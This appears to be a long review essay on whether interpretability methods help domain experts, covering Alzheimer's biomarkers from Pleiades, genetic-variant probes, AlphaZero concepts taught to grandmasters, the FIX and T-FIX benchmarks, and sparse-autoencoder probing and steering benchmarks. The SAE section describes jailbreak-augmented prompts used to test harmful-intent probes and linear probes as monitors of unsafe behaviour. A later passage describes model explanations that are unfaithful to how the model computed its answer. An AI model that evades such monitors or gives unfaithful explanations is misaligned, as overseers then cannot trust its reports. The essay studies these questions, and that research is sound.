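Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, and Prima Mente, which builds AI models for biology, wanted to use a model called Pleiades to learn something that biologists did not already know. Pleiades analyses cell-free DNA, the small fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood after cells die. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) describe three versions of the model, the largest with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, including tokens that mark methylation, a chemical change to DNA that helps control which genes are active.

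Prima Mente trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's disease from the activations that Pleiades produces for each fragment. The blood came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of the disease. The classifier combines the activations for all the fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person.

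Goodfire (2026), in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, investigated which properties of the DNA the Alzheimer's prediction depended on. Probes on the last layer of Pleiades predicted a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. Since a model may not use everything a probe can find, the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and estimated how much each of its features contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

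The importance of fragment length surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers were already studying fragment length as an early sign of disease, but Goodfire knew of no systematic attempt to use it for Alzheimer's.

The researchers then tested the idea without the neural network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave them 2,478 possible inputs for only 81 people, so they resampled the group 100 times and kept the 11 inputs that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples. They put these into a logistic regression, which a biologist can read in full.

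They tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the Oxford group mainly in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis and in how laboratories handled the samples. For comparison, they used the same procedure to test two older kinds of marker, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the DNA had come from.

| Inputs to the logistic regression | AUROC on the 25 test participants | 95% confidence interval |
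|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three combined | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the diagnosis in this cohort, because its whole interval is above 0.5. Whether it beats the older markers is less certain. Its interval overlaps with the one for methylation between 0.56 and 0.79, so the two could be equally good, but the overlap does not show that they are. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the two scores as independent, gives a difference of 0.23 with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both scores come from the same 25 people, so a calculation from their individual results could give a narrower interval. For now, the evidence favours fragment length but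 leaves real doubt, and the rise from 0.78 to 0.84 for the combined model is too small to interpret.

In a test of this size, one patient can change the result substantially. If 12 of the 25 patients had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the model's ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08.

Goodfire also ran the final classifier on a Parkinson's dataset, where it scored 0.51. The company suggests that the classifier may therefore be able to distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. But one would expect the same score if the classifier had learned a peculiarity in how laboratories collected the Alzheimer's samples. Its success on a separate cohort makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect a confounding factor instead of the disease.

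Goodfire is more cautious in this research post than in its marketing. In the post, it calls the result an early proof of concept. On its life sciences sales page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, it calls the same result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt). Goodfire also said in the post, in January 2026, that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to be public yet. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 UK sites and that it detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success. That figure is for the full model, so it doesn't show that the simple classifier works.

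Any new marker will also have to compete with established tests. By September 2026, the US regulator had cleared four blood tests for Alzheimer's (Rutgers Brain Health Institute, *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's*, 2026). NeurologyLive (2026) reports that the company behind one of them validated it on 1,142 adults with symptoms, and that 97.6% of its positive results agreed with brain scans or tests of spinal fluid. That figure measures something different from an AUROC for clinical diagnosis, but the test was clearly validated on more people than fragment length was. Fragment length may be more useful as an addition to such tests than as a replacement, since Niki and colleagues report that Pleiades and protein markers work better together.

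The biologists' contribution is hard to separate from that of the interpretability methods. Prima Mente supplied the model and the patient data, and limited the analysis to regions of the genome relevant to Alzheimer's. Knowledge of biology also made the result more believable. The researchers found that Pleiades represents DNA fragments of about 147 and 167 base pairs in a distinctive way. Cells wind their DNA around protein spools called nucleosomes, and these lengths match the DNA around one spool, without and with the stretch that links it to the next.

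However, a biologist who knew the cancer research might have tried fragment length without studying Pleiades. Goodfire did not compare its approach with this simpler one. It describes interpretability here as a way of choosing which hypotheses to test first. The result was actionable by that standard, because it led the team to prioritise fragment length, but it has not yet given doctors a reason to diagnose anyone differently.

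### Genetic variants at the Mayo Clinic

Goodfire's work with the Mayo Clinic uses far more data. When doctors sequence the genome of a child with a suspected genetic disorder, they often find variants whose effects nobody knows, and the family can wait years for a clearer answer. ClinVar, a public database, lists 4.2 million variants, about 2 million of them labeled "uncertain significance".

Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a variant causes disease. The probe compares the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, on the normal sequence and on the variant. On 839,000 variants that change a single letter of DNA, it reached an AUROC of 0.997 and did better than existing tools. It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although Goodfire had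 not trained it on any. The preprint, *EVEE*, reports that the probe also works on data from laboratory experiments measuring the effects of many mutations in genes such as BRCA1, which is linked to breast cancer.

Setting a task contributed as much to this success as working with experts did. The researchers had a clear target and could compare their probe with other methods. Specialists contributed mainly through the labels they had already given to variants in ClinVar. But doctors most need help with variants that have no clear label, and the score cannot directly measure how well the probe does on those.

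To explain each prediction, Goodfire trained further probes to detect known biological features, such as the sites where a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA, and measured how much each variant changed the probes' outputs. A language model then wrote an explanation from these changes and information about the gene. Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 well-documented variants. The average score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from the variant's basic record alone.

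The comparison suggests that the probes added something the language model would not have written without them, but it does not show that the explanations help anyone make a decision. Testing that would require geneticists to classify uncertain variants with and without the explanations, following Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that a test should match the claim. Goodfire agrees that the explanations are hypotheses that need expert review, and names laboratory experiments as the next step. Goodfire disclosed when it announced the partnership that the Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology.

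These probes can only detect mechanisms that biologists have already described. In Kim's terms, they translate what the machine represents into concepts that humans already have. To teach people something new, researchers need a way to find concepts that nobody has a label for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Kim and her colleagues attempted this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), they searched its activations for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

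AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers recorded the network's activations along these lines and looked for a vector v that told them apart:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activation at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activation at the same step of a worse line. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most of those entries zero. A vector of zeros also satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two sides. The vector v is meant to capture whatever the preferred plan increases, such as piece activity. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reverse the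 inequality.

The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, since these were less likely to be elementary. They started from positions where two versions of the program, one rated 75 points higher, disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting vectors still applied to only one position or captured something players already knew, so the researchers used two filters to remove them.

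The teachability filter tested whether another player could learn a concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

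To filter for novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games with its activations on positions from grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. This measures novelty indirectly, since a grandmaster may know an idea well even if it seldom appears in recorded games.

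In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

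| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept seems to involve quiet moves that improve a player's pieces and prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

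Another concept, which involved giving up material for space, was not taught successfully. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but afterwards rejected the right move in another because Black seemed able to keep the extra material.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits their counts gives a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant at 0.32, but might not be if the changes varied more.

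A bigger weakness is that only the machine student had a control. No grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, so the players may have learned only that strange-looking moves tended to solve the puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a control group would be more convincing, and it could consist of somewhat weaker players, who are easier to recruit.

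According to the preprint, the grandmasters in the last stage often wrote about AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They had noticed the idea but were not ready to rely on it. This matters for whether such teaching is actionable, because a concept that a player recognises but does not use will not change any games. The study did not track the players' tournament results. Gukesh became world champion in December 2024, but the study provides no evidence that the few dozen puzzles contributed to his title.

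The result is encouraging for Kim's view that experts can learn from a machine's concepts, but it comes from a small first test. Such a test is also unusually easy in chess, because AlphaZero plays well enough that answers can be graded against its moves. Hospitals have no comparable standard for checking whether a concept a doctor learns from a model is correct.

### What case reports cannot show

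Researchers rarely write up collaborations that came to nothing, for example because a doctor stopped answering emails or a biologist found nothing of interest in the features. The four published successes could therefore come from five attempts or five hundred. Incentives make this worse, since Goodfire has services to sell and the academic teams were presenting their own methods. Researchers can reduce the problem within a project by reporting what failed, as Schut and colleagues did with the concept their grandmaster did not learn.

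None of these teams ran the same project without the expert, either. In the pneumonia case, the records left out the treatment, so explaining the strange asthma rule required a doctor's knowledge. But a statistician might have noticed the rule and asked around until someone explained it, which would perhaps have taken a single conversation rather than a collaboration. In the Alzheimer's case, the biologists' work is so mixed in with the rest of the project that it is hard to guess what would have happened without them.

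Comparing a project with and without its expert would not show whether interpretability was needed. To find that out, the same experts would have to work without the method, for example by testing markers from cancer research directly. A case report that credits both the experts and the method usually doesn't show how much each contributed.

Some of the missing comparisons would be easy to run. Researchers could show the curves from the pneumonia model to doctors, statisticians and a current language model, and count how many real faults each group finds and how many good curves it wrongly rejects. The asthma example is too famous to use, but researchers could run the same test on a new hospital dataset after checking its suspicious patterns against treatment records. Wong's work in cosmology and surgery scores explanations against expert knowledge, and trials with clinicians compare decisions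 made with and without explanations. Comparing the three groups would test more directly whether a project needs an expert on the team.

Goodfire already announces some of its partnerships before they have produced results. If it and others also reported how each partnership ended, readers could start to judge how often collaborations fail and whether the published successes are typical.

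## Tests of whether explanations match what experts know

A team that depends on an expert has to find one for every new project. Wong's group at the University of Pennsylvania tried to get around this by turning what experts know into a score that other researchers can reuse. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2025) presents the first version, which covers six settings in cosmology, psychology and medicine. Four physicists and astronomers and two surgeons are among the paper's authors, and experts in each field helped decide what should count as a good explanation there.

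### Expert features in surgery and cosmology

Feature attribution scores every pixel in an image, but surgeons don't think in terms of individual pixels. Jin and colleagues therefore score groups of pixels, words or measurements. They call a group an expert feature if people in the field would recognise it as one meaningful thing.

One setting is keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, where the surgeon works from a camera image. Cutting the bile duct by mistake is a common and dangerous complication, and Jin and colleagues cite a study that traced 97% of such injuries to errors in the surgeon's visual perception. The model's task is to mark where it is safe and unsafe to cut. The expert features are the structures surgeons look for before judging this: the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct. Surgeons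 had already outlined these structures on 1,015 images, so the researchers could compare any proposed group of pixels with the outlines.

The cosmology setting uses mass maps, which are images of how matter is spread across a patch of sky. From a simulated map, a model predicts two numbers about the universe: Ωₘ, the share of its energy that is matter, and σ₈, which describes how much the density of matter fluctuates. The expert features are voids, which are large regions emptier than average, and clusters, which are small spots that are much denser. Jin and colleagues identify these by pixel value rather than by hand, counting a pixel as void if its value is below zero and as cluster if it is more than three standard deviations above zero. A group of pixels scores well if it is almost entirely void or almost entirely cluster.

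The form of expert knowledge also varies widely across the other four settings. For supernovae, a good group is a stretch of time in which brightness in one colour band changes along a straight line, with few gaps in the data. For politeness, it is a set of words close in meaning to a category from politeness research, such as apologies. For emotion, the researchers use a psychological model that places feelings on a circle by how pleasant and intense they are. For chest X-rays, they use 14 anatomical structures, but another AI model drew the outlines because they found no dataset with both outlines and diagnoses.

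### How FIXScore works

The score for one input is

FIXScore(Ĝ, x) = (1/d) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

Here x is the input, such as one surgical image, and d is the number of pixels in it. Ĝ is the set of groups that a method proposes. For each pixel i, aᵢ is the average of ExpertAlign(ĝ, x) over every group ĝ that contains the pixel, or 0 if no group does. Where experts have outlined regions, the alignment of a group is

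ExpertAlign(ĝ, x) = the largest value of |ĝ ∩ g\*| / |ĝ ∪ g\*| over all g\* in G\*(x)

G\*(x) is the set of outlined regions and g\* is one of them. The fraction divides the number of pixels that the group and the region share by the number of pixels in either, so a perfect match gives 1 and no overlap gives 0.

Suppose an image has ten pixels and the surgeon has outlined one region, the gallbladder, covering pixels 1 to 4. A method produces two groups of pixels, A (1 to 5) and B (5 to 8). Group A and the gallbladder together cover five pixels and share four of them, so group A's alignment is 0.8. Group B shares no pixels with the gallbladder, so its alignment is 0. Pixels 1 to 4 are only in group A and get 0.8 each. Pixel 5 is in both groups and gets the average of their alignments, 0.4. The other five pixels get 0. The total is 3.6, which divided by ten pixels gives a FIXScore of 0.36.

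Suppose a simpler method puts the whole image into one group. Four of the image's ten pixels belong to the gallbladder, so every pixel receives 0.4 and the FIXScore is 0.40. That is higher than the score for A and B together, although A matched the gallbladder almost exactly. A perfect outline would also score 0.40, because the six pixels outside it would count as 0. Jin and colleagues prove that perfect groups score 1 only when the experts' regions cover the entire input.

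### What the common methods scored

The lazy method was one of the baselines, and on the surgical images it won.

| Setting | Whole input as one group | Random groups | CRAFT | Archipelago | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.327 | 0.364 (Segment Anything) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.342 (Quickshift) |
| Mass maps | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.400 | 0.554 | 0.559 (Watershed) |
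| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | not tested | 0.257 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | not tested | 0.677 | 0.685 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | not tested | 0.053 | 0.118 (single words) |

Scores can't be compared across rows because each setting has its own measure of alignment. CRAFT and Archipelago are methods for explaining models. CRAFT looks for recurring concepts in a network's activations, while Archipelago looks for parts of the input that jointly affect the output. Segment Anything, Quickshift and Watershed only divide an image into regions.

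Jin and colleagues conclude that popular methods align poorly with expert knowledge and that the field needs better ones. The X-ray and supernova results give some support to this, since the best methods clearly beat both baselines there but still score far below 1. The surgical result is harder to interpret. A single group covering the whole image doesn't identify what matters in it, and its score is just the share of the image that the largest outlined region takes up. On the mass maps, random groups do nearly as well as the best method. The whole map scores 0.548, which is possible only if void and cluster pixels make up more than half of an average map, so almost any small group of pixels will appear to match expert knowledge fairly well.

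A formula can also fail to capture what experts know. Jin and colleagues write that a group split evenly between void and cluster pixels gets a purity of 0, but their printed formula gives it 0.5. In the emotion setting, the formula multiplies two distances, one of which is the average distance between the words in a group. That average is always zero for a single word, which makes the product zero, so "furious" and "the" would both get the maximum score of 0.76. The reported average score for single words is 0.118, so the code presumably computes something else. A psychologist could approve the idea behind the score without noticing either problem.

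### Scoring written explanations

Language models usually explain themselves in sentences, which have no pixels to compare. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to these explanations. It keeps five of the original settings, drops chest X-rays, and adds predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and cardiac arrest. Each task has about 100 examples.

The researchers first had OpenAI's o3 model survey the literature and propose criteria with citations. One expert per field then removed wrong items, added missing ones and checked that colleagues would accept the result. The surgical list includes the rule that only the cystic duct and cystic artery should be visible entering the gallbladder before anyone clips or cuts. The cosmology list includes the principle that large, frequent voids indicate a lower Ωₘ.

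In the original version, GPT-4o scored each explanation in three steps. It first split the explanation into claims that each make one point. It then discarded claims that the input did not support or that did not help explain the prediction, keeping 72% of all claims. Finally, it matched each remaining claim to the closest criterion and scored the match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). The final score was the average over all claims, with discarded claims counted as 0.

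Suppose the explanation for a sepsis prediction is that the patient is 72, has a high temperature, has raised glucose and seems distressed. Age over 65 is one of the criteria, so the first claim gets 1. Fever on its own meets only part of a criterion and gets 0.5. If the other two claims match no criteria, the explanation scores 1.5 out of 4, or 0.375.

The experts found a flaw in this procedure. One standard warning sign for sepsis requires at least two abnormal measurements, and an explanation may mention them in separate sentences that each look incomplete when scored alone. In a 2026 revision, Havaldar and colleagues therefore group related claims before scoring them and give each claim the score of its highest-scoring group. The experts' feedback led to a modest improvement that the literature survey had not produced.

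The checks on the scoring are less thorough. The paper's own authors, who had learned the criteria from the experts, reviewed 35 explanations and judged the splitting 94% accurate, the filtering 87% and the alignment labels 92%. They agreed only moderately on the last two steps, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The revision gives the same figures even though the scoring had changed, so they probably describe the old procedure.

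The experts reviewed 10 to 20 claims each and mostly agreed with the labels. The surgeon approved of giving no credit to claims that only locate the unsafe region on the screen, but noticed that some explanations described tissue that was not in the image. The astrophysicist objected to giving full marks to the claim that fading across all wavelengths points to a Type Ia supernova, because many short-lived objects fade that way. The sepsis expert pointed out that a risk factor for a disease is not a criterion for diagnosing it.

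### Does an expert-sounding explanation come with a better answer?

The first four models tested, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had average scores between 0.21 and 0.73, depending on the task and prompt. They did worst on surgery, where no average exceeded 0.39. Prompting them to reason step by step or question themselves did not reliably raise their scores.

The revision tests six newer models, which later releases have replaced. The surgical results below come from simply asking each model for an answer and an explanation. The overlap column shows how well the regions the model identifies as safe and unsafe match the surgeons', and the other columns show three AI judges' scores for the explanation.

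| Model | Overlap with surgeons' regions | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | GPT-5 mini as judge | Qwen2.5-VL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.014 | 0.681 | 0.538 | 0.686 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.149 | 0.777 | 0.757 | 0.643 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.273 | 0.665 | 0.753 | 0.666 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.290 | 0.625 | 0.677 | 0.594 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.216 | 0.666 | 0.697 | 0.617 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.201 | 0.660 | 0.685 | 0.594 |

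Claude Haiku 4.5 located the regions best, but every judge ranked its explanations last or nearly last. GPT-5.2 Pro got almost every region wrong, yet two of the three judges ranked its explanations first or second. Its overlap rose to 0.162 when it reasoned step by step, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. The pattern was similar for the mass maps, where the two Claude models predicted Ωₘ and σ₈ with the smallest errors but all three judges gave their explanations the two lowest scores.

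Havaldar and colleagues found almost no correlation between score and accuracy within each task. With 100 examples per task, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so they could have missed a weak correlation. Their conclusion that the scoring is robust to the choice of judge holds for the mass maps, at least for the bottom of the ranking, but not for surgery, where GPT-5.2 Pro ranks second, last or first depending on which model is the judge.

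### Agreeing with experts and being faithful to the model

Neither benchmark measures whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its answer. FIXScore depends only on the input and the proposed groups, so Segment Anything can score well without access to the model being explained. In T-FIX, the model writes a few sentences to justify its answer, but the scoring doesn't test whether they describe what it computed. A model could predict sepsis mainly from the patient's ward, write about age and blood pressure instead, and still get the highest score.

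Havaldar and colleagues accept the distinction and call expert alignment a third quality, independent of faithfulness and of plausibility (whether an explanation sounds reasonable to an ordinary reader). They say a good explanation needs all three. This is a fair defence of the score itself, but they also write that a high score suggests the model "thinks like an expert", which doesn't follow unless the explanation is faithful. An easy extra test would be to change the patient's age in the record from 72 to 40 and see whether the predicted risk falls. For an image, one could blank out the gallbladder and see whether the prediction changes.

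Jin and colleagues suggest that future work instead train models only on the features that match expert knowledge and report the models' accuracy. Such a model could not rely on anything else in the input, though it might still combine the approved features in ways no expert would. Wong's group has also worked with cosmologists on models that predict from groups of pixels, to look for relations between voids, clusters and the two cosmological numbers.

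Real discoveries may score badly too. Biologists writing criteria for Alzheimer's blood tests, for example, would probably have left out fragment length. FIX also gives low scores to some features that experts know about. The T-FIX list for cosmology includes filaments, the strands of matter that connect clusters, but FIX gives no credit for pixels with a density between the average and the threshold for a cluster. A group of pixels that traced a filament perfectly could therefore score close to 0.

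As a partial answer, the *FIX* benchmark's website says that explanations of mass maps can draw attention to new patterns if cosmologists can understand them. This works when the discovery is a new relation between familiar features. If a model found that the shape of voids reveals σ₈, the groups of pixels in its explanation would still be voids and would still score well. T-FIX is stricter because its criteria also cover relations. If a model correctly found that large voids sometimes go with a higher Ωₘ, its explanation would lose marks for including that relation. Neither benchmark can reward a feature that has no name yet.

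Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their list of expert features is incomplete and that they have no method for cases where experts disagree. Havaldar and colleagues add that several experts per field would have been better than one. Yet their instructions for adding a new field let a researcher have a language model generate the criteria and start scoring without consulting an expert. That would make the method much easier to reuse, but the criteria would contain only what a model can find in the literature. Also, the problem with the sepsis scoring was discovered because experts looked at the results.

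## Benchmarks on tasks set by interpretability researchers

Most benchmarks in interpretability involve no domain expert. Researchers choose a task that a model or an investigator should be able to do, such as recognising a harmful request, and compare methods that use the model's internals with simpler methods. Since early 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), to which the field had devoted much effort, have done poorly in these comparisons. Other internal methods have done better, though often by small margins.

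### A test on unfamiliar requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, such as catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something new possible on a task one can describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

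The researchers compared ordinary linear probes, which give a weight to every number in an activation, with sparse probes, which use only a few SAE features. They expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe has many weights and can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas a few features for ideas such as danger or violence should mean the same thing in any request.

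The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words in them. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the probes' training data.

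The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe also uses a model's activations, so this result favours one interpretability method over another and gives no reason to doubt that internals are useful. Smith and colleagues concluded that developers could already use linear probes as low-compute monitors for unsafe behaviour.

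### What reconstruction error missed

Reconstruction error, the DeepMind team's main yardstick until then, is the first term in the quantity that SAE training typically minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises each active feature. The formula has no term for harmful intent or any other concept somebody might want to find. It also sums the error over the whole activation, so whatever varies most affects the total most.

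Suppose harmful intent accounts for 0.5% of the variance in a model's activations. An SAE that dropped it and rebuilt everything else perfectly would still explain 99.5% of the variance, but a probe for harmful intent would have nothing to detect in the reconstruction.

Smith and colleagues measured a milder version of this loss by training linear probes on the reconstructions. Using reconstructions from the SAEs that DeepMind had already released lowered the AUROC by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 misranks about one pair of prompts in 1,000, and a loss of 0.048 raises that to about one in 20. Even a downstream test would have missed most of the damage if it had used only familiar prompts.

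Lost information is probably only part of the explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as the real signal, so making a probe sparse would not make it more likely to rely on the real signal. The team suspects a mixture of causes.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests reconstruction more directly, using synthetic data whose true features are known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may behave differently, but the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct most of its input from the wrong features.

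### The same question on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit linear probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, since two of its five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both.

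The researchers imagined a practitioner who has five standard ways to train a probe, picks whichever does best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options, to measure what SAEs add for someone who already has the alternatives. The practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

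Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very unbalanced classes, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these cases. They also tended to do worse when the inputs changed. For instance, one SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase.

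Some of the early enthusiasm came from weak baselines. An Anthropic team had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used every word of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last word. They then gave the ordinary methods a probe that learns which words to attend to, and the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on a baseline.

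They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstruct activations better for the same number of active features, but the improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance.

Smith and colleagues did not think their own result alone justified a change of direction, but together with this study and similar failures in steering and in removing knowledge from models, it persuaded them to deprioritise fundamental research on SAEs. They turned to questions such as how training changes a model, and kept SAEs as one tool among others. The benchmark thus helped change what a leading team worked on, and may have kept it from optimising the wrong metric for years. This does not make the work actionable by Orgad and colleagues' definition, because the decision was about interpretability research itself.

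### Steering against a written instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for steering with AxBench, a benchmark that later work has widely adopted. Each test pairs a concept with an ordinary instruction. If the concept is baseball and the instruction is to write a poem, the model should write a good poem with baseball in it. A language model grades the response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean

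score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or 0 if any grade is 0. A fluent poem that only hints at baseball gets 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A page of baseball talk that ignores the request for a poem gets 0. This matters because strong steering often makes a model express the concept and stop answering the question.

The 500 concepts came from labels that a language model had written for SAE features in the Gemma 2 models. This should have favored SAEs, since every concept had a feature supposedly devoted to it. In the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. The table gives scores for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, with the methods from the original comparison first and later ones below.

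| Method | What it does | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small adjustment to the activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains the model's weights | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering direction | 0.509 | 0.630 |
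| DiffMean | Subtracts one average activation from another | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE | Turns up the labelled feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | Trains a network to produce a steering vector from a description | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (2026) | Trains steering at every layer to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (2026) | Trains a network to move activations in several steps | 1.025 | 1.185 |

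In the original comparison, prompting performed best and fine-tuning generally came second. SAEs and DiffMean, the common way to compute a steering vector, were far behind.

AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in text, and internal methods did better on this task. On Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, DiffMean averages an AUROC of 0.942 and a linear probe 0.940, compared with 0.929 for asking a language model. But counting words reaches 0.914, so many of these concepts are easy to detect from vocabulary alone.

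Methods that do well on the detection half of the benchmark can do badly on the steering half. The linear probe is the worst steering method on the leaderboard but nearly the best detector. With SAEs, using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detects a concept raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering. Steering improves when researchers pick features by their effect on the model's output. An entry by Arad and colleagues that does this scores 0.546 on the 9B model, which is nearly three times the original SAE score and about half the score for prompting.

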